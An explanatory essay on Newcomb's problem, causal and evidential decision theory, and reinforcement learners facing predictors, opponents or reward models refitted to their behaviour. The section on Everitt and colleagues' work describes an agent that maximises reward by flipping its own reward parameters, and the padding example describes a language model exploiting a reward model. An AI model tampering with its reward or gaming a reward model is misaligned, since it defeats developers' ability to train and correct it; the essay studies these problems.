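# Retraining and Newcomb's problem: is a model refitted to an agent's behaviour responding to a cause or to the policy itself?

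## Newcomb's problem, causal diagrams and models refitted to an agent

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know which outcome its choice will bring. Someone predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction before the agent chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. It became famous because two plausible principles of choice lead to different decisions, and philosophers still disagree about which one to follow.

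A similar problem arises in practice in machine learning. An agent, such as a program that drives a car, plays a game or writes text, often works alongside a model that engineers have fitted to samples of its past behaviour. The engineers refit the model as the behaviour changes, so the agent's reward for an action comes to depend on how it has been behaving. Researchers disagree about whether this dependence is ordinary cause and effect spread over time or resembles the link between choice and prediction in Newcomb's problem. The description they choose can change which behaviour looks best.

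### The two boxes

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows these rules and the predictor's record.

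The principle of dominance favours two-boxing. One option dominates another when it gives a better result in every possible state of the world. Two-boxing gives $1,000 more than one-boxing whether or not the million is there, with $1,001,000 against $1,000,000 if it is and $1,000 against nothing if it is not.

Maximising expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, seems to favour one-boxing. The arithmetic in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), a magazine article on the puzzle, assumes a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. Two-boxing then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000, against $990,000 for one-boxing. For a predictor with accuracy *a*, the expected value of one-boxing is $1,000,000 × *a* and that of two-boxing is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *a*, so one-boxing has the higher expected value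 whenever *a* is above 0.5005, just above chance.

The two calculations differ in how they treat the probability that the million is in the box. The expected-value calculation puts it at 99 per cent for an agent who one-boxes and 1 per cent for an agent who two-boxes, while the dominance argument compares the options with the contents of the box held fixed. Holding an outcome fixed is a mistake when the choice affects it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He has forgotten that studying raises his chance of passing. Taking one box does not raise the chance that the million is there in this way, because the predictor has already acted. The choice is correlated with the contents of the box but does not cause them. A diagram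 helps to explain this more exactly.

### Conditioning and intervening

A causal diagram shows each quantity of interest, called a variable, as a point, and draws an arrow from one variable to another when the first directly causes the second. In the standard kind, following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, so nothing is its own cause. The diagram comes with probabilities for each variable's values, given the values of its direct causes.

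The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has an example that applies well here. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20 per cent of days, but she cannot feel it. The deficiency raises her chance of eating a banana on her way to work from 10 to 90 per cent and, separately, her chance of getting a migraine from 10 to 90 per cent. The causal diagram has an arrow from the deficiency to the banana and another to the migraine, but none between banana and migraine. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. The question is whether she should eat a banana.

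Suppose someone observes that Cheryl has eaten a banana. This is evidence of the deficiency, so the probability that she has it rises from 20 to about 69 per cent, and the probability of a migraine rises to about 65 per cent. On days without a banana, the probability of a migraine is about 12 per cent. Working out probabilities from the observed value of a variable is called conditioning. An intervention instead sets the variable from outside, for instance by tossing a coin each morning and giving Cheryl a banana on heads. It removes every arrow into the variable, here the arrow from the deficiency to the banana, and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on Cheryl's potassium, the probability of a migraine is 26 per cent whether or not she gets a banana.

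Evidential and causal decision theory are the two standard ways of turning this difference into advice. An evidential decision theorist conditions on the act: she picks the act *d* with the highest E[U | D = d], the expected utility given that the decision D turns out to be *d*. A causal decision theorist treats her own act as an intervention and picks the *d* with the highest E[U | do(D = d)], where "do" marks a value set from outside. For Cheryl, conditioning gives an expected utility of about −12 for eating the banana and −2.4 for leaving it, so she should leave it. Intervening gives −4.2 and −5.2, so she should eat it. Most people agree with the causal recommendation here, since leaving the banana would not improve her potassium level.

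Newcomb's problem has the same structure. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that a diagram of it with only causal arrows needs an extra variable for the agent's predisposition to take one box or two. The predisposition affects both the decision and the prediction, which determine the payoff. Conditioning on one-boxing makes a one-boxing predisposition likely, and therefore also a favourable prediction and the million. Intervening on the decision cuts the arrow from the predisposition, so the probability of the million stays at some value *q* whatever the agent does, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more for every *q*.

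MacDermott and colleagues also describe how to measure the two quantities, which matters for learning systems. Measuring the evidential one only requires watching similar agents face the problem and recording what they do and what they get. Measuring the causal one requires assigning actions to similar agents at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen.

There is less agreement about the boxes than about the banana. One-boxers argue that people who take one box end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem is odd and rewards irrationality, but many of them make a concession. According to the encyclopedia's entry on causal decision theory, they accept that if a person knew beforehand that she would face the predictor, it would be rational for her to cultivate a disposition to one-box. The disposition would come before the prediction and help to cause it. This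 concession matters little in the original problem, where the agent faces the boxes once and it is too late to cultivate a disposition. But an agent that keeps choosing while others keep updating their forecasts of it is always partly at the stage before the next prediction.

### Models refitted to an agent

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. For example, "take one box seven times in ten" is a policy, and taking one box this morning is an action that the policy produced. A refitted model is a predictor, an opponent or a reward model that engineers or an automatic process repeatedly fit to samples of an agent's behaviour. The agent acts under its policy, and some of its actions go into a record. The fitting process adjusts the model to that record, and the adjusted model helps to determine what the agent's next actions earn. The agent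 changes its policy in response, and the cycle repeats. The lag is the time between an action and the first refitted model that reflects it.

In the simplest case, a network takes the place of Newcomb's predictor and is retrained every night on a log of the agent's earlier choices. In a looser version, people play the predictor's role. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) considers a maker of self-driving cars who wants to know whether careful driving works better than a more aggressive style. The maker has the car choose between the two styles at random each day. Other drivers cannot tell which style the car is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving presumably does well. The maker then sells many careful cars. Drivers who have met or read about these cars learn that they rarely take risks, and cut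 in front of them more often. Journeys take longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit is lost. The paper notes that people have reported human drivers bullying timid automated cars. In the terms of the last section, the experiment measured an intervention on the action while other drivers' expectations stayed fixed, and selling the fleet then changed those expectations.

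An opponent trained against past play gives a second case. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors, scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and chooses rock 60 per cent of the time and the other two moves 20 per cent each. Against an opponent who chooses moves uniformly at random, the agent breaks even on average. An opponent who counts past moves and plays the best reply to their frequencies will settle on paper. Game theorists have studied this procedure since the 1950s as fictitious play. Against this second opponent, the same policy loses 60 per cent of rounds and wins 20 per cent, averaging −0.4 per round.

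The third case comes from the training of language models. Developers show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and train a network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the outputs people prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. Its outputs drift away from those used to fit the reward model, so the developers collect comparisons on newer outputs and refit the reward model. Suppose long, padded answers score well, and training has led the language model to pad everything. People who now see little else start to prefer the shorter answer in each pair, and the refitted reward model gives padding a lower score. The score for padding therefore depends on how much the language model has been padding. The action also has an ordinary causal effect on the score, because the reward model takes the output as input.

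In each case, the current model is fitted before the agent acts, so the agent cannot change the forecast or opponent it currently faces, as in Newcomb's problem. But its action is recorded and affects the next version of the model, and Newcomb's problem includes no next version.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, usually leaves the loop out. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) say this model fits poorly where other actors form a picture of the agent and respond to its policy "rather than merely to its realized actions". Their examples include drivers who anticipate an automated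 car's style and users who adapt to a recommendation system. It is not obvious that a refitted model belongs on that list, because it has access to the policy only through actions the agent has already taken.

### The payoffs

One numerical example will do for everything that follows. Bell and colleagues use a scaled-down Newcomb's problem with these rewards:

| | Prediction: one-boxing | Prediction: two-boxing |
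|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 15 | 5 |

The reward is 10 if the prediction is one-boxing, plus 5 if the agent takes both boxes. Two-boxing still dominates, since it adds 5 whatever the prediction. The larger amount is only twice the sure amount, compared with a thousand times in the original problem, so one-boxing needs a more accurate predictor, one that is right more than 75 per cent of the time, to have the higher expected value.

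In the version that Bell and colleagues study, the predictor responds to the policy. If the policy takes one box with probability *p*, the predictor also predicts one-boxing with probability *p*, in a separate draw. For a given *p*, one-boxing earns 10*p* on average and two-boxing earns 10*p* + 5, so the policy's average is 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 5*p*. An agent that always takes both boxes averages 5, one that chooses by a fair coin averages 7.5, and one that always takes one box averages 10. Whatever its policy, the agent would do better on this occasion by taking both boxes, but policies that do so more often earn less. Bell and colleagues relate this to their cars by treating two-boxing as a manoeuvre that lets other drivers cut in at no risk. The manoeuvre is the better move in any given encounter, but it is bad for a car to be known for making it.

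### Two meanings of "Newcomb-like"

People use "Newcomb-like" in two senses, and a situation can be Newcomb-like in one sense but not the other. In the evidential sense, which MacDermott and colleagues use, the action is evidence about something that affects the outcome but that the action does not cause. Cheryl's banana is an example. In the policy sense, which Bell and colleagues use, the outcome depends directly on the policy and not only on the action taken.

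Suppose a predictor forecasts the agent's actual choice and is right 99 per cent of the time, whatever policy the agent follows. The choice is excellent evidence about the prediction but does not cause it, so the situation is Newcomb-like in the evidential sense. It is not Newcomb-like in the policy sense, because one-boxing earns 9.9 on average and two-boxing 5.1 (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 15), however often the agent one-boxes. Bell and colleagues remark that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent this version. A learner that tries both actions and keeps a running average of the payoff from each will end up one-boxing without using any decision theory.

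If the predictor instead reads the policy and the agent follows a fair coin, the average payoffs are 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing. They would be different if the coin were biased, so the policy sense applies. But if the agent knows that it is following the coin, it learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice, because the prediction is favourable half the time whichever way the coin lands. The evidential sense therefore no longer applies. This is the effect behind the "tickle defence" of evidential decision theory, which holds that once an agent knows the common cause of its choice and the prediction, the choice itself adds no evidence. An agent unsure of its own policy would still learn something about it, and so about the prediction, from watching itself choose.

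A refitted model fits each description only partly. Suppose an agent has taken one box for months, the network has learned to forecast one-boxing, and the agent then switches permanently to taking both boxes. If the network is refitted after every round, the agent earns 15 in the first round after the switch, because the forecast still reflects the old habit, and 5 in every later round. If the reward depended directly on the policy, it would drop to 5 immediately. The reward therefore follows the policy in the long run, but round by round, past actions affect it by changing later forecasts.

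Bell and colleagues observe in a footnote that an environment can always estimate a policy's action probabilities by sampling, and they treat the result as dependence on the policy. A defender of the ordinary causal picture would say that a sample consists of actions, which have causes and effects like anything else. The question is which description is right for a model refitted to an agent's behaviour, and whether the choice affects what the agent should do or what a learning agent will end up doing.

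On one view, retraining is ordinary causal influence, and an unrolled diagram, which has a separate copy of each variable for each time step, makes this visible. Bell and colleagues take a different view, that some environments respond to the policy itself. A correct model must then let rewards depend directly on the policy, as their Newcomblike decision processes do. MacDermott and colleagues keep the causal diagram but add the rule that governs each variable, including the agent's policy. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses the best decision rule, whereas under causal decision theory it chooses the best act. The added rules let the diagram represent functional decision theory as one more kind of intervention.

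## The view that retraining is ordinary cause and effect over time

The simplest account of a refitted model treats it as something an agent's actions affect after a delay, much as they affect a reputation. A restaurant that serves a bad meal tonight keeps the customers already seated but loses some of next month's. That later loss gives it a reason to cook well, and explaining this requires no new theory of choice.

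The puzzle appears when a causal diagram has one node for the agent's behaviour, one for the model, and an arrow each way between them. These arrows form a loop, which standard causal diagrams do not allow. Unrolling the diagram, so that each round has its own copy of every variable, removes the loop.

### Unrolling the loop

Take the language model from the padding example and number the rounds of training. The answers from round *t* supply the comparisons to which developers fit the next reward model. That model scores the answers in round *t* + 1, and the scores determine how the policy changes after that. The part of the diagram that matters most is a chain:

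policy (*t*) → answers (*t*) → comparisons (*t*) → reward model (*t* + 1) → reward (*t* + 1)

The remaining arrows show that the reward in round *t* depends on that round's answers and on the reward model then in use, and that it affects the policy in round *t* + 1. If the developers start each fit from the previous reward model, another arrow runs from each reward model to the next. Every arrow leads from something earlier to something later, so no path returns to where it began.

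Suppose an engineer replaces the language model's answers in round *t* with short ones. This intervention cuts the arrow from the policy to the answers but leaves the arrow from the answers to the comparisons. People therefore compare short answers, the developers fit the next reward model to those comparisons, and the score for padding in round *t* + 1 differs from what it would have been. The reward model of round *t* stays the same. In Newcomb's problem, an intervention on the choice affects the payoff but not the prediction, because no arrow leads from the choice to the prediction. In retraining, the intervention changes the next round's prediction.

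The chain also has a testable consequence. The policy affects the later model only through the actions, so once an observer knows the recorded actions, knowing the policy as well should not help them predict the next model. Suppose one agent always takes one box, and another tosses a fair coin that happens to favour one box five nights running. A network retrained on the log of choices gets the same five entries from both agents and learns the same thing. If the environment responded to the policy itself, the two agents would face different forecasts. The example supports the causal reply to the footnote in which Bell and colleagues count sampling as dependence on the policy, because an estimate can only be as good as the actions in the sample.

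### Reward parameters with a time index

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) worked out diagrams of this kind in detail in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They worried that an agent might earn more reward by changing the program that computes its reward than by doing its task. Their causal influence diagrams are causal diagrams that mark the agent's decisions with squares and the rewards it tries to maximise with diamonds.

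Their model starts from a Markov decision process and gives the reward function adjustable parameters Θ, with a separate copy for each time step. The reward at step *t* is R(S*ₜ*; Θ*ₜ*), the score that the current parameters give the current state. The parameters at step *t* + 1 depend on the parameters, state and action at step *t*, and on the reward function that the designers intended. This dependence covers both the users' legitimate updates and any interference by the agent, so a reward model that developers refit to the agent's behaviour can be described in the same way.

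An agent's first action can then affect the next reward in two ways. It can change something in the world that the agent is rewarded for (A₁ → S₂ → R₂), or it can change the reward function that scores the next state (A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂). Both paths are ordinary cause and effect, and an agent that maximises its total reward may use either.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the function to +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock. Two other squares hold the reward parameters for rocks and diamonds, and stepping on one flips its value between −1 and +1. An agent that only wants reward does best by setting both parameters to +1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds.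 The agent influences its future reward function by walking onto a square, so its behaviour can be explained without a predictor or any correlation between its choice and a forecast.

Everitt and colleagues explain the limits of their diagrams. If no path leads from an action to a variable, the action cannot affect it. If a path exists, the action may affect the variable, but the diagram alone does not show whether it does or by how much. One answer's effect on a reward model that developers fit to a million comparisons could be real but too weak to matter. The paper models an agent that learns while acting in the world. Everitt and colleagues expect many of the results to carry over to training that alternates between gathering data and learning, which is closer to the reward-model case, but they leave this to further work. Designers can respond to the arrow, for example by building agents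 that judge their plans by their current reward function, though the arrow into the later parameters remains.

### Opponents that learn between rounds

The same diagram describes an opponent that learns, with the opponent's policy in place of the reward model. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, when the agent plays rock, the opponent's count for rock goes up. Paper is then more likely to be the opponent's best reply in later rounds, which changes the agent's later results. The opponent's reply in the current round depends only on counts from earlier rounds.

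Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) set out the general version in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. In each round, the two players follow fixed policies through a whole game. The opponent then updates its policy with its own learning algorithm, the agent chooses its next policy, and they play again. Lu and colleagues treat this sequence as a larger game in which the state is the pair of policies from the previous round, a move is the choice of a new policy, and the reward is the score from one whole game. In their simplest games, the agent can see this state and the opponent's update depends on nothing else, so the larger game is an ordinary Markov decision process. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses the same timing, with learners that update after each match based on that match.

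Agents that take account of the opponent's learning do better. Many algorithms are "naive learners", which treat the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Naive learners typically end up defecting against each other for good. An earlier method called LOLA, which calculates the opponent's next learning step and takes it into account, was one of the first to discover the tit-for-tat strategy of copying the other player's last move. The method of Lu and colleagues plans over a hundred updates in the simple games and exploits naive learners almost as well as possible. It does not need to know how the opponent learns, because general-purpose reinforcement learning on the larger game is enough. This is good evidence that treating a refit as a delayed effect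 works in practice, at least in small games with one learning opponent.

A critic could reply that some of these opponents respond to the policy rather than to actions. In the simple games, Lu and colleagues calculate each player's expected score exactly from the two policies, without sampling any moves, so the opponent's update depends on the agent's move probabilities. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) writes the opponent's next internal state as η*ₜ*₊₁ = U(η*ₜ*, θ₁, ξ*ₜ*), where θ₁ is the agent's parameters and ξ*ₜ* is what the opponent observes, including the agent's action. Two agents with different parameters could then face different opponents in the next round even if they made the same moves.

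A defender of the causal account can accept this, because the causal arrow still runs from round *t* to round *t* + 1. When each round is a whole game, as in the larger game of Lu and colleagues, the action is the choice of a policy, and an intervention that sets the policy for one game affects the opponent in the next. An arrow from the policy to something in the same round would be harder for the defender to accept.

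The model in Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, seems to have such an arrow. In it, the environment adapts to the learner, as when users change their habits in response to a recommendation system or chatbot. The rewards in round *t* depend on the previous round's environment and on the policy that the learner deploys in round *t*. But a round is long enough for the learner to deploy its policy, for users to encounter it and adjust, and for the rewards to reflect that adjustment. If the round were divided into shorter steps, the users' reaction would come after the policy's first effects on them. Everitt and colleagues similarly assume that dividing continuous time into fine enough steps should make little difference.

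Rank and colleagues also assume that the effect of the environment's past fades over time. If the learner deploys the same policy in every round, the environment settles into a final state that depends on the policy and not on where the environment started. On the causal account, "the reward depends on the policy" is true of this final state, and the unrolled diagram describes how the environment reaches it. It is less clear that this account fully covers the model of Rank and colleagues, because their equations take the policy itself as an input, and the idea that users react to what they have seen is an interpretation of those equations.

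### A predictor that repeats the last choice

The payoff example allows an exact calculation. Suppose the predictor always forecasts that the agent will repeat its choice from the previous round. This is a refitted model with a sample of one and a lag of one round.

The reward is 10 if the forecast is one-boxing, plus 5 if the agent takes both boxes. Taking one box therefore lowers the agent's current reward by 5, but it makes the next forecast one-boxing instead of two-boxing, which adds 10 to the next reward whatever the agent does in that round. The choice has no further effects, because the forecast after that repeats a later choice. The table shows the rewards for an agent whose first forecast is two-boxing.

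| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-box in every round | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One-box in round 1 only | 0 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| One-box in every round | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The value of the later gain depends on the discount factor γ, the weight from 0 to 1 that the agent gives to reward one round later relative to reward now. Taking one box in any round is worth −5 + 10γ compared with taking both, so an agent that reasons only about causes will one-box when γ is above one half. At γ = 0.9, each one-boxing choice is worth 4, and always one-boxing is worth 40 more than always two-boxing. At γ = 0.4, each one-boxing choice loses 1. If engineers refit the model more slowly, the gain arrives later and the threshold rises.

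Evidential decision theory gives the same advice here. If the agent remembers its last choice, it already knows the current forecast, so its present choice cannot be evidence about that forecast. If the agent also has a settled plan for later rounds, conditioning on the choice and intervening on it give the same expected values. In Newcomb's problem the values differ because the agent does not know what the predictor has forecast.

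This predictor also reproduces the averages that Bell and colleagues get from a predictor that responds to the policy. If an agent takes one box with probability *p* in every round, then it took one box in the previous round with probability *p*, independently of what it does now. Its average reward is therefore 5 + 5*p*, as before. The agent's previous choice replaces the predictor's separate draw. The two predictors can't be told apart from long-run averages alone, but they can be from a log of each round, because this predictor's forecast always matches the agent's previous choice and the other's often doesn't.

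The same numbers suggest an answer to the car maker story. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin each round to decide what to take. Within the round, two-boxing averages 10 and one-boxing averages 5, so two-boxing looks better. In the following round, however, the average reward is 12.5 after one-boxing and 2.5 after two-boxing. The randomisation was sound, but the first comparison left out the effect on the next round. The car maker likewise judged each driving style by that day's journey, when part of its effect fell on later journeys. In practice, the longer comparison would be much harder to make for cars than for boxes, because one careful drive changes other drivers' expectations very slightly and the effect is spread over every similar car on the road.

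The prisoner's dilemma that Lu and colleagues use is the payoff example with every reward divided by 5 and then reduced by 3, cooperation replacing one-boxing, and the opponent's move replacing the forecast. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, mutual defection gives each −2, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 0 while the cooperator gets −3. A tit-for-tat opponent, which copies the agent's last move, is therefore equivalent to the predictor that repeats the agent's last choice, and cooperating with it is better under the same condition on γ.

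Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran learning algorithms on this problem. Their rewards are those of the payoff example divided by 10, minus 1. They describe the game as a prisoner's dilemma against one's past self, and model it as a partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden state is the agent's own last action. They set the discount factor γ to 0 to test whether a learner meant to maximise only immediate reward would really ignore future rewards. At this value, the calculation above favours two-boxing. Learners that used REINFORCE, a basic method that makes an action more likely when high reward follows it, almost always took the equivalent of both boxes.

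Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and usually takes the action with the higher estimate, with an occasional random choice, gave a different result. In three runs out of five it cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the agent mostly repeating itself. It tends to cooperate in rounds where it has just cooperated and the reward is already higher, so it attributes to its present action reward that its previous action produced. It made this mistake because it could not observe its last action. If it could, it would compare taking one box with taking both under the same forecast and find that taking both always gives a higher immediate reward. The mistake brings it more reward per round than correct short-sighted play would. A learner can therefore end up one-boxing without valuing the future or having a correct picture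 of the causes, which is a reason not to infer from behaviour alone that an agent has understood the delayed effect.

### What a learning agent comes to believe

Unlike the agent in the lag-one calculation, which knew how the predictor worked, a learning agent has to find out. In the comments on Finnveden's forum post *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski, two researchers on the theory of learning agents, disagreed about what such an agent would find.

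Kosoy objected to the usual way of posing the problem, in which the agent is given a finished model of the world and must decide what to do. A realistic agent has to learn its model, and learning normally takes many rounds. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, she wrote, any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing, because that choice brings the money. In the learned model, one-boxing causes the box to be full. She added that the causal relationships in this model are not physical ones.

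Kosoy had described reinforcement learning as resembling causal decision theory. This puzzled Finnveden, who thought that the simplest reinforcement learners end up with the policy that evidential decision theory recommends. Kosoy answered that the resemblance lies in the model, which has arrows from past actions and observations to the current observation but none into the actions, which the agent sets to whatever it wants. This is the unrolled diagram with every action treated as an intervention.

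Kosoy's argument covers two cases, and the causal account of retraining needs only the second. In the first, the predictor forecasts each choice correctly, and the agent learns that its choice affects a box the predictor has already filled. This belief is useful but physically false. In the second, the predictor learns from past choices, so the belief is both useful and true. Demski had asked about a predictor much slower than the agent. Kosoy replied that an agent could include such a simple learner among the possibilities it considers from the start, and would then work out that one-boxing for long enough causes the predictor to fill the box.

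Kosoy's claim about "any" algorithm needs qualifying when the forecast lags behind the choice. The lag-one calculation favours two-boxing for an agent with a low discount factor, and the REINFORCE learners of Krueger and colleagues did the equivalent. Kosoy also wrote that an agent would struggle to learn from experience that a predictor responds to the probability of a choice and not to the choice itself. Bell and colleagues study this kind of predictor.

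### Demski's objections

Demski accepted that learning and decision should not be treated separately, but he gave three reasons to doubt that a learning agent would one-box when it should. One is that an agent that discounts future reward will two-box if its encounters with the predictor are far enough apart, because the extra reward now outweighs everything that one-boxing would bring later. If the agent discounts by 1 per cent a day, its discount factor falls to the threshold of one half after 69 days, so with a longer gap it would take both boxes from the lag-one predictor every time. Kosoy replied that such an agent should take both boxes, because it values the present gain more.

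Demski thought that something was still wrong. The agent two-boxes at each encounter, yet it would like to be the sort of agent that predictably one-boxes, and it would commit itself to one-boxing next time if it could. He compared this to people whose preferences about the future change when the future arrives. Kosoy agreed that the agent would commit itself if the predictor could see the commitment. Against the lag-one predictor, promising now to one-box in the next round is worth γ(−5 + 10γ), which is negative whenever γ is below one half, so the agent does not want to make the promise. If the predictor could see the promise before making its next forecast, the promise would be worth at least 5γ, and the agent would want to make it. The regret that Demski describes therefore requires a predictor that responds to something besides past actions. He conceded that two-boxing makes sense against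 a predictor whose first guess is fixed or random, if the discounting is steep enough.

He then supposed that the predictor is right on the first round. The predictor and the agent have each other's programs and some time to think, and the predictor learns what the agent will do by working through similar problems before they meet. An agent that would one-box gets 10 in the first round instead of 5, however little it cares about the future. The unrolled diagram can't explain this gain, because the agent has not yet taken any action that could have caused the forecast.

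Kosoy doubted that the case was coherent, because an agent with much more computing power than the predictor can work out the forecast and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent could do this but would have no reason to. Kosoy also replied that the agent must somehow have learned that such predictors get the first round right, perhaps by meeting many of them one after another. In that case its model would again have one-boxing as the cause of the predictor's cooperation.

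This reply is right about behaviour, since the learner does end up one-boxing, but it gives less support to the view that the influence is ordinary causation. If each new predictor forms its forecast by reading the agent's program, the agent's choice with one predictor has no physical effect on that predictor's forecast, just as in the original problem. If the predictors pass on records of earlier meetings, each choice does affect later forecasts, and the series of predictors is just a longer series of rounds.

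The first-round objection fails against a model that engineers fit only to samples of the agent's past behaviour, since in the first round the model has no data and can be right only by luck. Real systems are a little more complicated, because the first model an agent meets may have learned from an earlier version of that agent. Its forecast could then be accurate from the start, and the new agent's choice would be evidence about the forecast without causing it, as in Newcomb's problem. This resemblance lasts until the engineers refit the model to the new agent's own choices.

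Demski's remaining objection concerns the end of the series. If an agent knows that it is facing its last such problem, no later reward depends on its choice, so it will take both boxes. A predictor that can foresee this will forecast two-boxing, and the agent will get less than a predictable one-boxer would. He added that if the final forecast is bound to be two-boxing, one-boxing in the round before gains nothing, so the agent takes both boxes there as well, and the reasoning repeats backwards through the series. Kosoy did not answer this objection directly, but said that the agents that interest her start out ignorant and need a long future in which to learn.

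With the lag-one predictor, the agent does take both boxes in the last round, but this gives it no reason to do so in earlier rounds. The forecast for the last round is whatever the agent did in the round before, and a favourable forecast adds 10 even if the agent then takes both boxes. Over ten rounds without discounting, starting from a forecast of two-boxing, an agent that one-boxes nine times and then takes both earns 95. One-boxing throughout earns 90, and two-boxing throughout earns 50. The backward reasoning requires a predictor that anticipates the agent's choice in the last round, and this one only copies the previous choice.

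A more capable refitted model could learn to predict two-boxing in the final round. Suppose the agent plays many ten-round games, and engineers refit the predictor after each one, using the round number and the agent's earlier choices in the game as inputs. The model soon learns that the agent takes both boxes in round ten. One-boxing in round nine then gains the agent nothing in round ten, so an agent that cares only about the current game stops doing it. After the next refit the model predicts two-boxing in round nine as well, and one-boxing disappears one round at a time. Each cause still precedes its effect, so the unravelling is no evidence against the causal description. It does refute the assumption that an agent facing a refitted model will one-box once it understands the causes. To one-box in the final round, the agent must also care about the next game, where taking both boxes now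 will lower its payoff by 10.

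## The view that the environment responds to the policy itself

The causal account of retraining adds up the later effects of each action. This is easy for a predictor that copies the agent's last choice. It is harder when thousands of copies of an agent act under one policy, or when an agent does best by being unpredictable. Supporters of a second view think that in such cases one should evaluate the policy, and that a model of the environment should include the policy among its inputs.

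### Rewards that depend on the policy

Bell and colleagues formalise this idea as the Newcomblike decision process. It differs from a Markov decision process only in that the rules for the next state and the reward depend on the policy π as well as on the current state and action. The policy gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. Both rules must be defined even for actions the policy never takes, so one can ask what would happen if a car known never to force its way into traffic did so once.

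The payoff example, with a predictor that responds to the policy, is a process of this kind with one state and two actions. If the policy takes one box with probability *p*, one-boxing is worth 10*p*, two-boxing is worth 5 + 10*p*, and the policy is worth V(*p*) = 5 + 5*p*.

Taking both boxes is better by 5 at every *p*, yet the best policy is *p* = 1. If the agent raises *p* by 0.1, it gives up the extra 5 in one more round out of ten, which lowers its average payoff by 0.5. It also gets the favourable forecast in one more round out of ten, which raises its average payoff by 1. Comparing the two actions under any single policy shows only the loss, because both actions then have the same chance of a favourable forecast.

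The Bellman optimality equation, which most reinforcement learning relies on, fails here. It sets the value of a state under the best policy equal to the value of the best action in that state. Under the best policy in the payoff example, the state is worth 10, but the best action is worth 15.

A second difference from the ordinary model is that an optimal policy may have to randomise, whereas every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that never does. Bell and colleagues show this with an example adapted from a problem that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in the 1970s. Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and a traveller must choose a city. Death predicts the traveller's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. Avoiding Death is worth 10 and meeting him is worth 0. A traveller who always picks the same city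 gets 0, and one who tosses a fair coin averages 5, the best possible result. Under the coin toss, neither city is better, so the reason to toss the coin isn't a reason to prefer either action.

### A fleet of careful cars

The self-driving cars show why this matters outside puzzles. The maker's trial measured the value of two actions under only the half-and-half policy. Based on that trial and the example's payoffs, the maker would build two-boxing into every car and expect to earn 10, but the fleet would earn 5.

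The causal account requires the maker to count the later effects of each manoeuvre, which are very hard to measure one car at a time. Changing the whole fleet's policy has a large effect, and the policy is what the maker chooses. This is the strongest practical argument for the second view. The action-by-action sum may be correct in principle, but the maker needs V(*p*), which trials on single cars cannot provide.

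In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, a viewer who would enjoy a cat video may not click on it because she expects the system to fill her recommendations with cats. The success of the suggestion then depends on the system's habits as well as on the suggestion itself. They also think it might matter whether a driving policy is simple enough for people to predict. But most of a car's surroundings respond only to what the car does, and they don't claim otherwise.

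Game theorists have a similar model, the Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply. The car company could be the leader and human drivers the followers. Bell and colleagues prefer not to assume a best reply, because most people do not reason carefully about rare disasters such as crashes and have a simplified picture of how the cars behave. Their model allows drivers to react in any way, so it does not predict how they will react.

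### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that have the highest value when the agent is following that policy. The idea comes from philosophers who wanted to separate a decision from the act that carries it out. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and each action drawn from it as the act. In the payoff example, two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing whatever policy the agent follows, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time, which is the worst policy available.

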